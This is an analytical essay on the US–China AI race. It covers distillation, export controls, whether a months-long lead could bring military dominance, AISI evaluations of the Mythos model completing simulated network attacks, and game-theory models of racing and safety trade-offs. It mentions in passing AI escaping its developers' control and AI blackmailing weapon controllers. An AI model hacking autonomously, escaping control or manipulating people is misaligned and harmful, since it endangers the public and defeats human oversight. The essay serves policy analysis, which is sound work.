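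That kind of copying, called distillation, trains one model on another's answers. A developer sends the stronger model a large number of questions and uses the responses as training examples. The developer can target particular skills by choosing the questions, as the think tank CNAS (2026) explains. Companies often distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but American companies object when a competitor distils their models without permission. Toner (2026) told the Senate that Anthropic had traced more than 16 million exchanges through over 24,000 accounts to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. China's embassy called similar accusations against Moonshot entirely unfounded, according to Heffernan.

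According to Heffernan's summary of an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, the United States has about 16 times as much training compute, which would imply a lead of about 13 months. Distillation lets followers recover roughly half of that, leaving about six and a half months. The 13-month figure is plausible, since Epoch's conversion between compute and index points gives about 15 months. Distillation's contribution is harder to establish, because smuggled chips and more efficient methods also help followers.

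The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that the steady lag is a sign of distillation, because a copier keeps arriving a few months after the original. This is weak evidence, because a follower that relied on published ideas, or that started later and improved at the same rate, would also stay a steady number of months behind.

Distillation can pass on only what the stronger model reveals in its answers. American companies block many dangerous requests, so a copier may find few examples of advanced hacking. This would be consistent with The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, which suggests that distillation may explain K3's weak results. Stealing a model's parameters would avoid this limit and close the gap to that model at once, but the thief would still need enough chips to run it, and the leader would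 keep improving. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, lists smuggled chips, data centres abroad and distillation among the ways Chinese companies keep up, but doesn't mention stolen parameters.

Researchers who change jobs take their knowledge with them. Moonshot's chief executive and Tencent's chief AI scientist both returned to China from the United States. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* treats such cases as exceptions. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones and have fewer chips for experiments.

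### What widens a gap

Chinese companies have far less computing power than their American rivals. Anthropic cites an analysis of product plans at Nvidia, the leading American maker of AI chips, and its Chinese competitor Huawei. Under those plans, Huawei will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. Anthropic also cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions. Anthropic does not say in its text who produced the analysis or the estimate.

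The 4% figure makes the gap between the countries look larger than it is. Nvidia sells chips around the world, and Chinese companies buy, smuggle or rent some of them. 80,000 Hours estimates the American advantage at about 16 times, not the 25 times you would calculate from the 4% figure. Huawei's share can also fall while its production grows. If Nvidia's output tripled and Huawei's grew by half, Huawei's share would fall from 4% to 2%.

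Money also widens the gap between American and Chinese companies. Heffernan reports a Goldman Sachs projection that the largest American technology companies would invest about $764 billion in 2026, against $102 billion for their Chinese counterparts. In 2025, Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, partly because it is hard to charge for a model that anyone can download. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian points out that power is of little use for AI without the chips.

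A shift towards post-training, in which developers teach an existing model to handle particular tasks, may also favour the leaders. Qian cites an estimate that post-training used about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute in early 2024 and is projected to use 55% by late 2026. Post-training requires specialised data and practice tasks, and China's industry for supplying them is at a very early stage.

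Unreleased models could widen the gap between leaders and followers without outsiders noticing, even while the gap between released models shrinks. Anthropic argues that more compute allows more experiments, which produce better algorithms, and that strong models increasingly help to build their successors. A company that reserves its best model for its own researchers gets that help, while its rivals can neither use the model nor distil it.

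### How export controls are meant to lengthen the lag

The US government restricts sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The chip restrictions are meant to slow Chinese companies now by limiting their training runs and experiments, while the equipment restrictions are meant to stop China from making equivalent chips later. China lacks the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and it can't produce enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Kyle Chan testified to a House committee in April 2026 that chip controls and limited capital were the main constraints on Chinese laboratories' access to compute.

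The controls have large gaps. They cover the sale of chips but not their use over the internet, so a Chinese company can rent the same chips in another country. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models this way in Southeast Asia. American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion in servers to China. The US government has also eased its licensing rules for some chips while moving to restrict others, according to an AFP report on TechCentral.ie.

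Critics reply that the controls encourage China to develop its own chips and to get more out of the ones it has. Xi Jinping has pushed for a self-sufficient AI industry. Anthropic answers that Beijing's main chip programmes began years before the controls, and that finding more efficient methods takes a great deal of compute. Anthropic competes with the companies it wants to restrict, but executives at leading Chinese laboratories have also complained about chip shortages.

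The early start of Beijing's programmes shows that it wanted its own chips anyway, but not how much harder China has tried since the controls began. If the 2% forecast for 2027 is right, Chinese substitutes will not close the gap soon. The critics' argument is stronger over a longer period. Controls that slow China for three years could matter a great deal if superintelligence arrives within that time, and much less if it takes ten years and China has built its own supply chain by then.

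### Have leads grown as progress sped up?

Measured in months, leads have not clearly grown. Open-weight models needed more than a year to match GPT-4, but by December 2025 AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months. On hacking, AISI measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025 and four to seven months in July 2026. Epoch's general measure of the gap rose from three months to four. Epoch's October figure for hacking was six to seven months, but it comes from different tests from AISI's, so the two figures don't establish a rise. The technology writer Dan Wang, quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, describes Chinese models as "sometimes a bit closer to US models, sometimes a bit further".

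A steady lag can still mean a growing difference in capability if progress speeds up. At the faster pace METR has measured since 2024, a six-month lag means a factor of about four in capability, up from about two at the earlier pace.

If the lag does grow to nine months, faster self-improvement in American AI need not be the cause. Ahmed attributes that risk to export controls and a crackdown on distillation, both of which would slow Chinese companies even if American progress did not speed up. The lead would be better evidence for Schmidt's scenario if it kept growing while Chinese companies' access to chips and American models stayed the same.

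## Could a short lead be turned into lasting power over a rival?

A better model gives a state power over a rival only after people put it to use. They need access to the model and then have to connect it to networks or weapons. Factories may have to build new equipment, and soldiers have to learn to operate it. A new missile defence system requires all of these steps, but hackers can skip most of them, so a cyber attack is the option most likely to be completed within a lead of months.

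### How long the steps take

In its policy paper on China, Anthropic claims that a government could field a new capability in targeting, hacking or drone coordination in "weeks, not years". This is plausible for software that runs on equipment an army already owns, but the company gives no example. The political scientist James Fearon is more doubtful in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He writes that even a brilliant AI design for a drone swarm would need factories and thousands of small decisions by people who want different things. The armed forces would then have to make thousands more decisions before the swarm was useful to them.

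Past cases give a rough idea of how long it takes to get access to a new model, build weapons and prepare troops. Access can be quick if the developer cooperates. About 50 organisations had Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model capable of hacking, in early April 2026, and Anthropic offered it to about 150 more in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). New weapons take far longer. The Manhattan Project began in 1942 and took almost three years to produce a working atomic bomb, even with wartime priority. The United States chose a builder for the F-35 fighter in 2001 and had its first squadron ready in 2015. Training and moving troops also takes months. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition spent more than five months preparing forces whose weapons already existed.

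The ranges below are rough estimates based on these cases.

| Step | Hacking | New software for existing weapons | A new weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | days to 2 months | days to 2 months | days to 2 months |
| Design, integration and testing | weeks | 2 months to 1 year | 1 to 8 years |
| Production | none | up to 3 months | 1 to 4 years |
| Training | weeks | 2 to 6 months | 6 months to 1 year |
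| Use | hours to weeks | weeks to months | weeks to months |
| Total | 1 to 4 months | 5 months to 2 years | 3 to 14 years |

Only hacking can clearly be done within six months. But a slow process doesn't by itself cancel a lead, because the follower has to go through the same steps. If both states take three years to turn a model into a weapon, the state that is six months ahead in models gets the weapon six months earlier.

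A lead in models grows or shrinks when one state is faster than the other at turning models into fielded weapons. Suppose the leader is six months ahead in models but needs 24 months to field a weapon, while the follower needs 15. The follower then fields the weapon three months before the leader.

The leader also has to achieve something decisive while it alone has the weapon. If each side makes 50 weapons a month, a six-month head start gives the leader 300 before the follower has any. Five years after the leader starts production, it has 3,000 and the follower has 2,700, which is close to parity.

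### The Gulf War comparison

Situational Awareness makes the most detailed case that a lead in AI could become military dominance. Aschenbrenner's main example is the Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, and the coalition had no clear advantage in numbers, yet the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner puts this down to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, which gave the coalition guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and better sensors.

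He argues that a lead of one to three years could have the same effect, because billions of automated scientists would make a century of military progress in less than a decade. At ten times the normal speed, a lead of two to three years would equal 20 to 30 years of progress, and a six-month lead would equal only five. Producing a Gulf War gap in six months would require military technology to advance 40 to 60 times as fast as usual, so his claim about months depends on an intelligence explosion.

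The coalition's advantage also differed from a lead in AI. The coalition already had its weapons, and its crews had practised with them for years, whereas a state that leads in AI has better models but still has to build the weapons. Iraq had no nuclear weapons and could not have matched the coalition within six months.

Aschenbrenner names three ways a lead of months could be decisive: hacking that shuts down a rival's armed forces, small drone swarms that threaten its leaders and their families, and engineered diseases. These need much less industry than the robot armies he describes elsewhere, so they suit a short lead better. But even a successful threat to the rival's leaders would leave its nuclear weapons in place and under someone's control.

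### Could the leader disarm a nuclear rival?

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably let its owner destroy the nuclear forces that give a rival a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a first attack. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines and the trucks that carry mobile missiles, millions of tiny drones could sabotage warheads, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile.

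Fearon thinks a short lead is very unlikely to give a state lasting power over a rival that has prepared its forces well. He argues that nuclear weapons changed international politics because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion too dangerous. The United States has far more warheads, soldiers and money, yet it has not forced North Korea to give up its weapons. Fearon writes that a serious conflict between nuclear powers resembles an auction more than a wrestling match. The side that cares more about the outcome can bid higher by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, even if it is weaker in every other way.

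To escape this, the leader would need either a first strike that destroys nearly everything or a nearly perfect defence. If a first strike had to destroy 100 submarines, launchers and bombers, with an independent 99% chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying all of them would be only 37%. With a 99.9% chance for each target, it would rise to 90%.

The defender can also make the search harder by building decoys, keeping bombers in the air, or moving missile submarines into large lakes where hostile ships can't follow. Fearon draws on Edward Geist, who argues that perhaps no computer could combine signals from so many sensors into a reliable picture when the defender is trying to fool the sensors.

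Missile defence would also have to be almost perfect to protect against a nuclear attack. Aschenbrenner cites Iran's attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which Israel and its allies reportedly intercepted 99%. If the missiles had been nuclear, the three that got through could have destroyed three cities. Fearon adds that a rival could use missiles that change course unpredictably, or avoid missiles altogether by sending nuclear torpedoes into ports or smuggling small bombs into the country in advance. Russia has developed a long-range nuclear torpedo, Poseidon, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defence.

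A cyber attack on the systems that control nuclear weapons would not require finding submarines. The usual protection is an air gap, or physical separation from outside networks. This separation is incomplete because commanders have to reach submarines and mobile launchers by radio. Fearon suspects that strong encryption combined with printed tables of random codes could protect those radio links. Even if an attack cut the links, the effect would be temporary, so the attacker would have to bomb the weapons or overthrow the government before the links came back.

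Fearon's argument is stronger for forces prepared for such an attack than for today's forces. Digging in, building decoys and separating networks all take time, and a rival that starts only when the leader already has superintelligence might finish too late. But none of these measures requires advanced AI, so a worried government can begin years earlier. Countermeasures can also be dangerous themselves, such as hiding a nuclear bomb in a foreign city to restore deterrence.

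A short lead could still matter a great deal in a conflict short of nuclear war. Fearon grants that better targeting could help the first state to get it seize or hold territory that a nuclear rival considers less than vital, such as in a Chinese attack on Taiwan. He compares this to the drones that helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh. If one side could also find every flaw in its own networks while disabling the other's, he thinks it might gain a large temporary advantage. These gains would be serious but well short of a decisive strategic advantage.

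### Economic growth and the spread of AI

Aschenbrenner also expects robots to produce economic growth of tens of percent a year, so that the leader's economy would dwarf its rivals' within a decade at most. Whether that happens depends on how long a rival's growth stays slower. If both economies grow by 30% a year and one starts six months earlier, the head start makes its economy only about 14% larger. If the rival is stuck at 3% for ten years, the leader's economy becomes about ten times as large relative to the rival's as it was at the start. A six-month lead in models does not explain why the rival's growth would stay that low for so long.

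Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that being first to invent something has rarely decided which country grows faster. In an interview with Wang (2025), published as *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, he says that the leaders of past industrial revolutions were the countries that spread general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, through their whole economies, and not necessarily those that monopolised the newest inventions. His historical cases are Britain, the United States, Germany and Japan (Good Authority, *Who will win the AI race?*, 2025). Ding attributes much of the difference to education and training, which give a country enough people who can put a new technology to work. He expects the contest over AI to be a "diffusion marathon" lasting decades, according to an interview reposted as Climateer Investing's *China vs.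 USA* (2026).

If he is right, a country six months behind in models could still come out ahead by putting them to use sooner. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told Congress that Chinese policymakers want roughly this, and that they treat AI as a general-purpose technology for the economy rather than aiming for AGI. Even Anthropic, which considers model quality the most important part of the competition, concedes that faster adoption could outweigh having less intelligent models.

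Ding's history is less relevant to sudden military uses of AI, such as a cyber attack, which doesn't need a well-trained national workforce. Ding (2023) told the Senate Intelligence Committee that his argument concerned economic competition and had "less bearing" on other ways AI could affect national security. He has studied military uses separately with Allan Dafoe, in work that includes *Engines of Power* (2021), which compares AI with electricity. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude from this research that AI is unlikely to bring quick military dominance, because military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons.

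The history is also hard to apply to superintelligence. Electricity spread slowly because people had to redesign factories and learn new trades. If AI systems could do the redesign and robots could do the building, superintelligence might spread much faster, though the leader would still have to make the robots first.

### Is any single step decisive?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether being first to reach any particular level of AI capability would make a state dominant. Advocates of racing seem to assume that some level gives a decisive advantage over everyone below it, even a rival only one level behind. The two philosophers find it at least as plausible that the advantage depends on the size of the gap. On their numbered scale of capability levels, a state at level 30 might be able to dominate a state at level 15 but not one at level 29.

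How many months that gap represents depends on the pace of progress. If each level takes three months, about as long as training a frontier model can take today, a gap of 15 levels is a lead of almost four years. If each level takes two weeks, the same gap is a lead of seven months. The argument against a short lead is therefore strong at today's pace but much weaker in an intelligence explosion.

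Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that a leader could get far enough ahead. Each advance at the frontier may take more resources than the last, while a follower can distil or steal the leader's models. On a common five-level scale of computer security, only level five would stop a determined attack by a powerful state. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't think a company could reach level five in a few months. A rival that could not copy the leader might try to sabotage it instead.

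An intelligence explosion could turn a short lead into a large gap in capability. One reply is that a decisive advantage requires someone to stay in control of the AI, and very rapid progress makes losing control more likely. This is a good reason to doubt that the leading state would benefit from an explosion, but it doesn't show that the gap between the two sides would stay small. The rival would be no safer facing an AI that had escaped its developers than facing one they still controlled.

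The two philosophers call the size of a future lead an open question, and their arguments only modestly reduce the expected gain from racing. Better security would weaken their point about theft. AI could help companies improve their security, but it could also help thieves.

### Could superintelligence break these limits?

Advocates of racing can reply that obstacles such as decoys, air gaps and slow factories reflect the limits of what humans know how to do, and that an AI far more intelligent than any general might find a way around them. Aschenbrenner writes of weapons that nobody can yet imagine, and of a way to switch off all of a rival's nuclear weapons from a distance.

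Fearon compares this argument to Calvinball, a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* in which the players make up the rules as they go, because for every countermeasure, someone can imagine an AI that defeats it. He also thinks the argument proves too much, because if AI could do anything that physics allows, no country could trust even its own leaders with it, and the sensible policy would be to stop everyone from building it.

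Fearon suggests some limits that would hold for any intelligence. An AI can't predict a coin toss it can't observe, so a general who picks the direction of an attack by tossing a coin in private keeps it secret until the order goes out. It also can't reliably forecast events that depend on vast numbers of small interactions, because it will never have the necessary information. But Fearon admits these limits are loose, and he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control a rival's weapons.

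States can test some parts of the reply. A navy can try out new sensors on its own submarines, an army can fire interceptors at its own missiles, and a government can let an AI attack copies of its own networks. If AI began to succeed easily in those tests, Fearon's case would be weaker. But no state can rehearse a whole disarming strike, and practice against its own forces would not reveal a rival's hidden decoys. The leading state would have to rely on a simulation, perhaps one that the AI had built on assumptions no human could check.

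A leader who wants to be sure of success would therefore have good reason to hold back even if the AI's plan would in fact work, though a reckless leader might go ahead. Fearon thinks few leaders would see enough benefit in a surprise nuclear strike to accept that risk, although he doesn't rule it out.

### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–49

The closest historical precedent for a decisive lead is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, four years before the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. That lead was eight times as long as the one in Schmidt's story, but the United States did not use it to control the Soviet Union. During those years Moscow tightened its hold on eastern Europe, and in June 1948 it blockaded West Berlin. The United States responded by flying in food and coal.

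The United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had nuclear weapons, partly because it had too few of them. It had about nine bombs in 1946 and about 50 in 1948, not enough to be sure of defeating such a large country. Its bombers would have needed bases abroad, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe in response. The United States had also cut its forces from about 12 million to about 1.5 million within two years. Few Americans wanted another war, and many found the idea of attacking first repugnant. The government also expected its monopoly to last longer. Shortly before the first Soviet test in 1949, American intelligence considered 1953 the most likely date for it.

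The Soviet Union caught up partly by copying, since its spies inside the Manhattan Project had passed on the design of the bomb. Dan Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, expects something similar with AI. Unless superintelligence is decisive immediately, he sees no reason why the United States would keep a monopoly on it any better than it did on the bomb. The institute's Sam Roggeveen adds that being first mattered greatly in the Second World War, when one side could use the weapon to end the fighting, but he is less sure that coming second, or even fourth, made as much difference in the Cold War.

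The comparison with the atomic bomb understates, in some respects, what an AI lead could do. A leading model can help to build its successor, which a bomb cannot do. The Americans had to produce uranium or plutonium for each weapon, but a developer can copy a model in minutes and run as many copies as its chips allow. A state could also use AI to enter a rival's networks undetected.

In other respects, the comparison with the American nuclear monopoly overstates what a short lead in AI could achieve. Until 1949 the Soviet Union could not strike back with nuclear weapons, and China can do so today. The American lead this time is also months rather than years, and Chinese companies already know most of the methods. The case doesn't show how far American restraint was a choice. A more ruthless government might have threatened war in 1946, and nobody knows whether Stalin would have given in.

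### What the Mythos interval was worth

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the 32-step simulated attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. Within weeks, it was no longer the only model to have done so. By May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also finished the attack in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in six.

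The simulated network had no staff trying to stop the intruder, and setting off alarms carried no penalty for the model. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had a way in, but that the tests could not show whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. A military command network should be much harder to break into than the simulation.

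Anthropic gave the model to defenders first, through its Project Glasswing programme. The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software within about a month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as an earlier Anthropic model had helped it find two versions before. So access to a model can produce useful results within weeks, as Anthropic's policy paper claims, at least when the work is entirely in software.

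Repairs went more slowly. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked the company to slow down. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and by convention users then get about 45 days to install the repair before anyone publishes the details. The whole process therefore takes about two months for a typical flaw, and more than four if the fix takes nearly the full 90 days maintainers are allowed. Companies that own their code can move faster. Customers of a related Anthropic product used another model, Claude Opus 4.7, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

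These are the company's own figures. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and objects that Anthropic asks for trust without releasing the details. AISI's independent results support the claim that Mythos was ahead at carrying out long attacks, but they don't settle whether it was ahead at finding flaws.

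Defenders had about four months before a comparable model became available to anyone, when Z.ai released the open-weight GLM-5.3 in August. In tests that Anthropic published in September, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*. That difference could easily be chance. GLM-5.3 was further behind the newest American models on longer attacks. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that it completed three of 13 scenarios set by the security firm Irregular, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test.

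It is harder to say how much an attacker could have gained in those months. China's security minister, Chen Yixin, called Mythos and a hacking version of GPT-5.5 a "disruptive upgrade", but Martin (2026) notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that he did not accuse anyone of using them against China. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it to get deeper into critical American infrastructure.

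An attacker has an important advantage over a defender with the same model, because the defender has to fix every serious flaw while the attacker needs only one that is still open. Fixing a flaw also doesn't remove an intruder who has already used it to get in and created another way back. An attacker who spent four months quietly entering networks could therefore keep some of that access after everyone else had caught up. But using the access to cause damage would alert the victim, who could then search for the intruder and rebuild the affected systems.

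## When is racing the rational choice?

Even if a lead of months can bring lasting power over a rival, racing for it may be a mistake, depending on how dangerous the race is and what the rival does. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives a way to work out when racing is rational.

### A game between two states

The United States and China each choose between racing and holding back. If both hold back, each scores 0. If only one races, it gains an advantage worth V and the other loses V. If both race, each is equally likely to win, so on average neither gains from the contest itself. Racing can cause a catastrophe, such as a loss of control over AI systems, in which each country loses C. The probability of a catastrophe is q if one country races and p if both do. The table gives the American scores, and China's mirror them.

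| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 0 | −V − qC |
| United States races | V − qC | −pC |

If China holds back, racing is better for the United States when V is greater than qC, the expected loss from the danger of racing alone. If China is racing anyway, the United States faces the risk q whatever it does, and joining in raises that risk only from q to p. Racing is then better when V is greater than (p − q)C.

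These thresholds allow four different games. The examples below use V = 10 and C = 100, so a catastrophe is ten times as bad as losing the race.

| q | p | Score from racing alone | Score if only the rival races | Score if both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 5 | −15 | −10 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 15% | 20% | −5 | −25 | −20 | Trust game |
| 5% | 20% | 5 | −15 | −20 | Chicken |
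| 15% | 30% | −5 | −25 | −30 | Restraint is always better |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, but if both race, each gets a payoff of −10, when both could have had 0 by holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute this view of the AI race to advocates of racing and reject it. If the view is right, a promise alone to hold back is worth little, because each country would gain by breaking it.

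In a trust game, each country prefers to hold back if the other does, because racing alone would bring an expected loss of 5. But if the other races, a country that holds back still faces most of the danger and also loses the contest. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each country expects the other to do. With these numbers, a country should race if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to race.

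Some critics of racing think the United States and China are really in a trust game. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts how two heads of AI companies described their own preferences in similar terms. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

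In a game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. In an AI race of this kind, each country wants to be the only one racing. If its rival is already racing, a country does better to hold back, because a second racer would add 15 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. A country can gain by publicly vowing never to slow down, since a rival that believes the vow will hold back. In a trust game, the same vow would start a race that neither side wanted.

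When V is below both thresholds, a country should hold back even if its rival races. It may lose, but racing would add more danger than winning is worth.

Bessent argues that America can't pause because China won't. If he is right about China, his argument is sound in a prisoner's dilemma or a trust game. In a game of chicken, however, a state does better to hold back if its rival is certain to race.

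### What a decisive lead changes

A decisive lead means a larger V. If V rises from 10 to 30 in the trust game above, racing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. But a short lead is most likely to be decisive when progress is very fast, and fast progress may also leave less time to keep the systems under control. If fast progress raised q to 40% and p to 50%, the thresholds would be 40 and 10, and the game would again be a trust game. If q were 20% and p were 60%, it would be a game of chicken. So even if a lead would be decisive, racing may not be rational.

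The result depends on V as a share of C, so two people who agree on every probability can still disagree about racing. Someone who considers defeat as bad as the catastrophe would set V equal to C, and should race at any risk short of certainty. Bessent comes close to this view when he says that nothing else would matter if China pulled away. Someone who thinks the catastrophe could be human extinction, and that a world led by the rival would be bad but survivable, would set V at a small fraction of C.

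### Trading safety for speed

Real developers can also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this choice. Each team has a level of capability and picks a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that the project succeeds rather than causing a disaster.

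If a team succeeds, it gets 1 and each losing team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. A disaster gives every team 0. Teams with an enmity of 0 therefore don't care who wins, while at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead, Δ, divided by the enmity, e, up to a maximum of one. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. To overtake it, the follower has to cut its own safety to just under s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). The follower does better by overtaking whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader chooses no more safety than that.

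If dropping every precaution would save a team 20 months, a six-month lead is worth 0.3 on the model's scale. At an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. At an enmity of 0.5, its safety level is 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40%. If all the precautions took only six months, the same lead would allow complete safety even at an enmity of 1.

In this model, the prospect of a decisive lead raises enmity because it makes coming second worse. Faster growth may also make a six-month lead larger in terms of capability, which would let the leader be more careful. If the capability lead and the enmity both doubled, the leader's safety level would stay the same.

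Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowledge can make a race more dangerous. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum. The higher the maximum, the more skill matters relative to cutting corners. The table applies their formulas to two teams.

| Maximum capability | Enmity | Risk if teams know no capabilities | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if both know both |
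|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Complete ignorance, in which a team doesn't know its own capability, is the safest condition in every row. With full knowledge, each team knows both its own capability and its rival's, so two closely matched teams can see how little extra risk would put one of them ahead. With private knowledge, each team knows only its own capability, and the weak teams take the risks. Full knowledge is at least as dangerous as private knowledge at maximum enmity, but it can be safer at lower enmity, as the last row shows.

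Adding teams usually raises the risk. With a maximum capability of 1, an enmity of 1 and full knowledge, going from two teams to five raises it from 67% to 83%. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With a maximum capability of 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to beat four others than to beat one.

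### Luck and information

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, consider that assumption too strong and allow for luck. In their model, a state's chance of winning depends on how far its performance exceeds its rival's and on decisiveness, a number that sets how reliably a small lead wins the race. A state that is ahead by 0.3 wins 57% of the time if decisiveness is 1 and 95% of the time if it is 10. Decisiveness in this sense is different from a decisive strategic advantage, which is something the winner gets.

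Emery-Xu and colleagues found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. When luck plays a larger part, cutting corners improves a state's chances less, so states have less reason to do it.

Luck also weakens the finding that knowing each other's capabilities makes a race more dangerous. States compete less when they learn they are far apart in capability, but cut safety drastically to win when they learn they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the first effect outweighs the second unless the race is highly decisive, so public knowledge of capabilities is usually safer than private knowledge. They also found that the race becomes more dangerous as the total risk depends more on the loser's precautions.

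The leading AI company has changed often, so small leads have not been decisive in this sense. An intelligence explosion could change that if the first company to start one pulled steadily away from the rest.

### When a follower gambles

A state that is behind can wait and hope to catch up, or it can deploy the technology it has. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models this choice over many rounds. The states learn more about the technology over time, and in each round they decide whether to deploy it and which version to use. A more powerful version is more likely to win the contest but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

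The follower's reasoning is simplest when waiting would mean certain defeat. Let the harm from defeat be e and the harm from a disaster be 1, and suppose that deploying now wins with probability w, causes a disaster with probability d, and otherwise ends in defeat. Deploying is the better choice if e(w + d) is greater than d. If e is 0.8, the chance of winning is 20% and the chance of disaster is 10%, then e(w + d) is 0.24, which is more than 0.10, so the follower deploys. If e is only 0.3 and the chance of winning is 10%, with the same chance of disaster, then e(w + d) is 0.06 and the follower waits.

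In the full model, the follower gambles when enmity is high and its weaker technology has a real chance of winning. A race with a clear leader can then be more dangerous than a tie. A follower that catches up understands the technology better, so it can deploy a system as powerful as its earlier one at less risk. The leader may also deploy early to end the race before the follower causes a disaster. If enmity is moderate or the follower is too far behind to win, the follower waits, and a clear lead is safer than a tie.

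A country that is six months behind in AI has a better chance of winning with what it already has than one that is several years behind. So a short American lead may be more dangerous than a long one, provided that Chinese leaders would see second place as a disaster. Stafford and colleagues found that lower enmity never increases the risk in their model, whereas widening or narrowing the gap can raise or lower it.

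They also found that safer technology can lead to more disasters. In one of their examples, where enmity is low, both states deploy their most powerful versions as long as deploying them carries a risk below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, the follower can be content to wait, and above 20% the leader can be too. Safety research that lowered the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore lead both states to deploy, and the overall chance of a disaster would rise.

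### The suicide region

Under some conditions, two states might both launch systems they expect to leave them worse off. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls this range of conditions the suicide region.

In a simplified example, launching an AI system costs 5, the first of two states to launch wins a prize, and the other gets nothing. Whichever state launches, there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe in which each state loses 100. Going first is therefore worth the prize minus 25, and coming second is worth −20. A state prefers going first to coming second whenever the prize is above 5, but launching leaves it better off than before only if the prize is above 25. If the prize is between 5 and 25, both states rush to launch at an expected loss.

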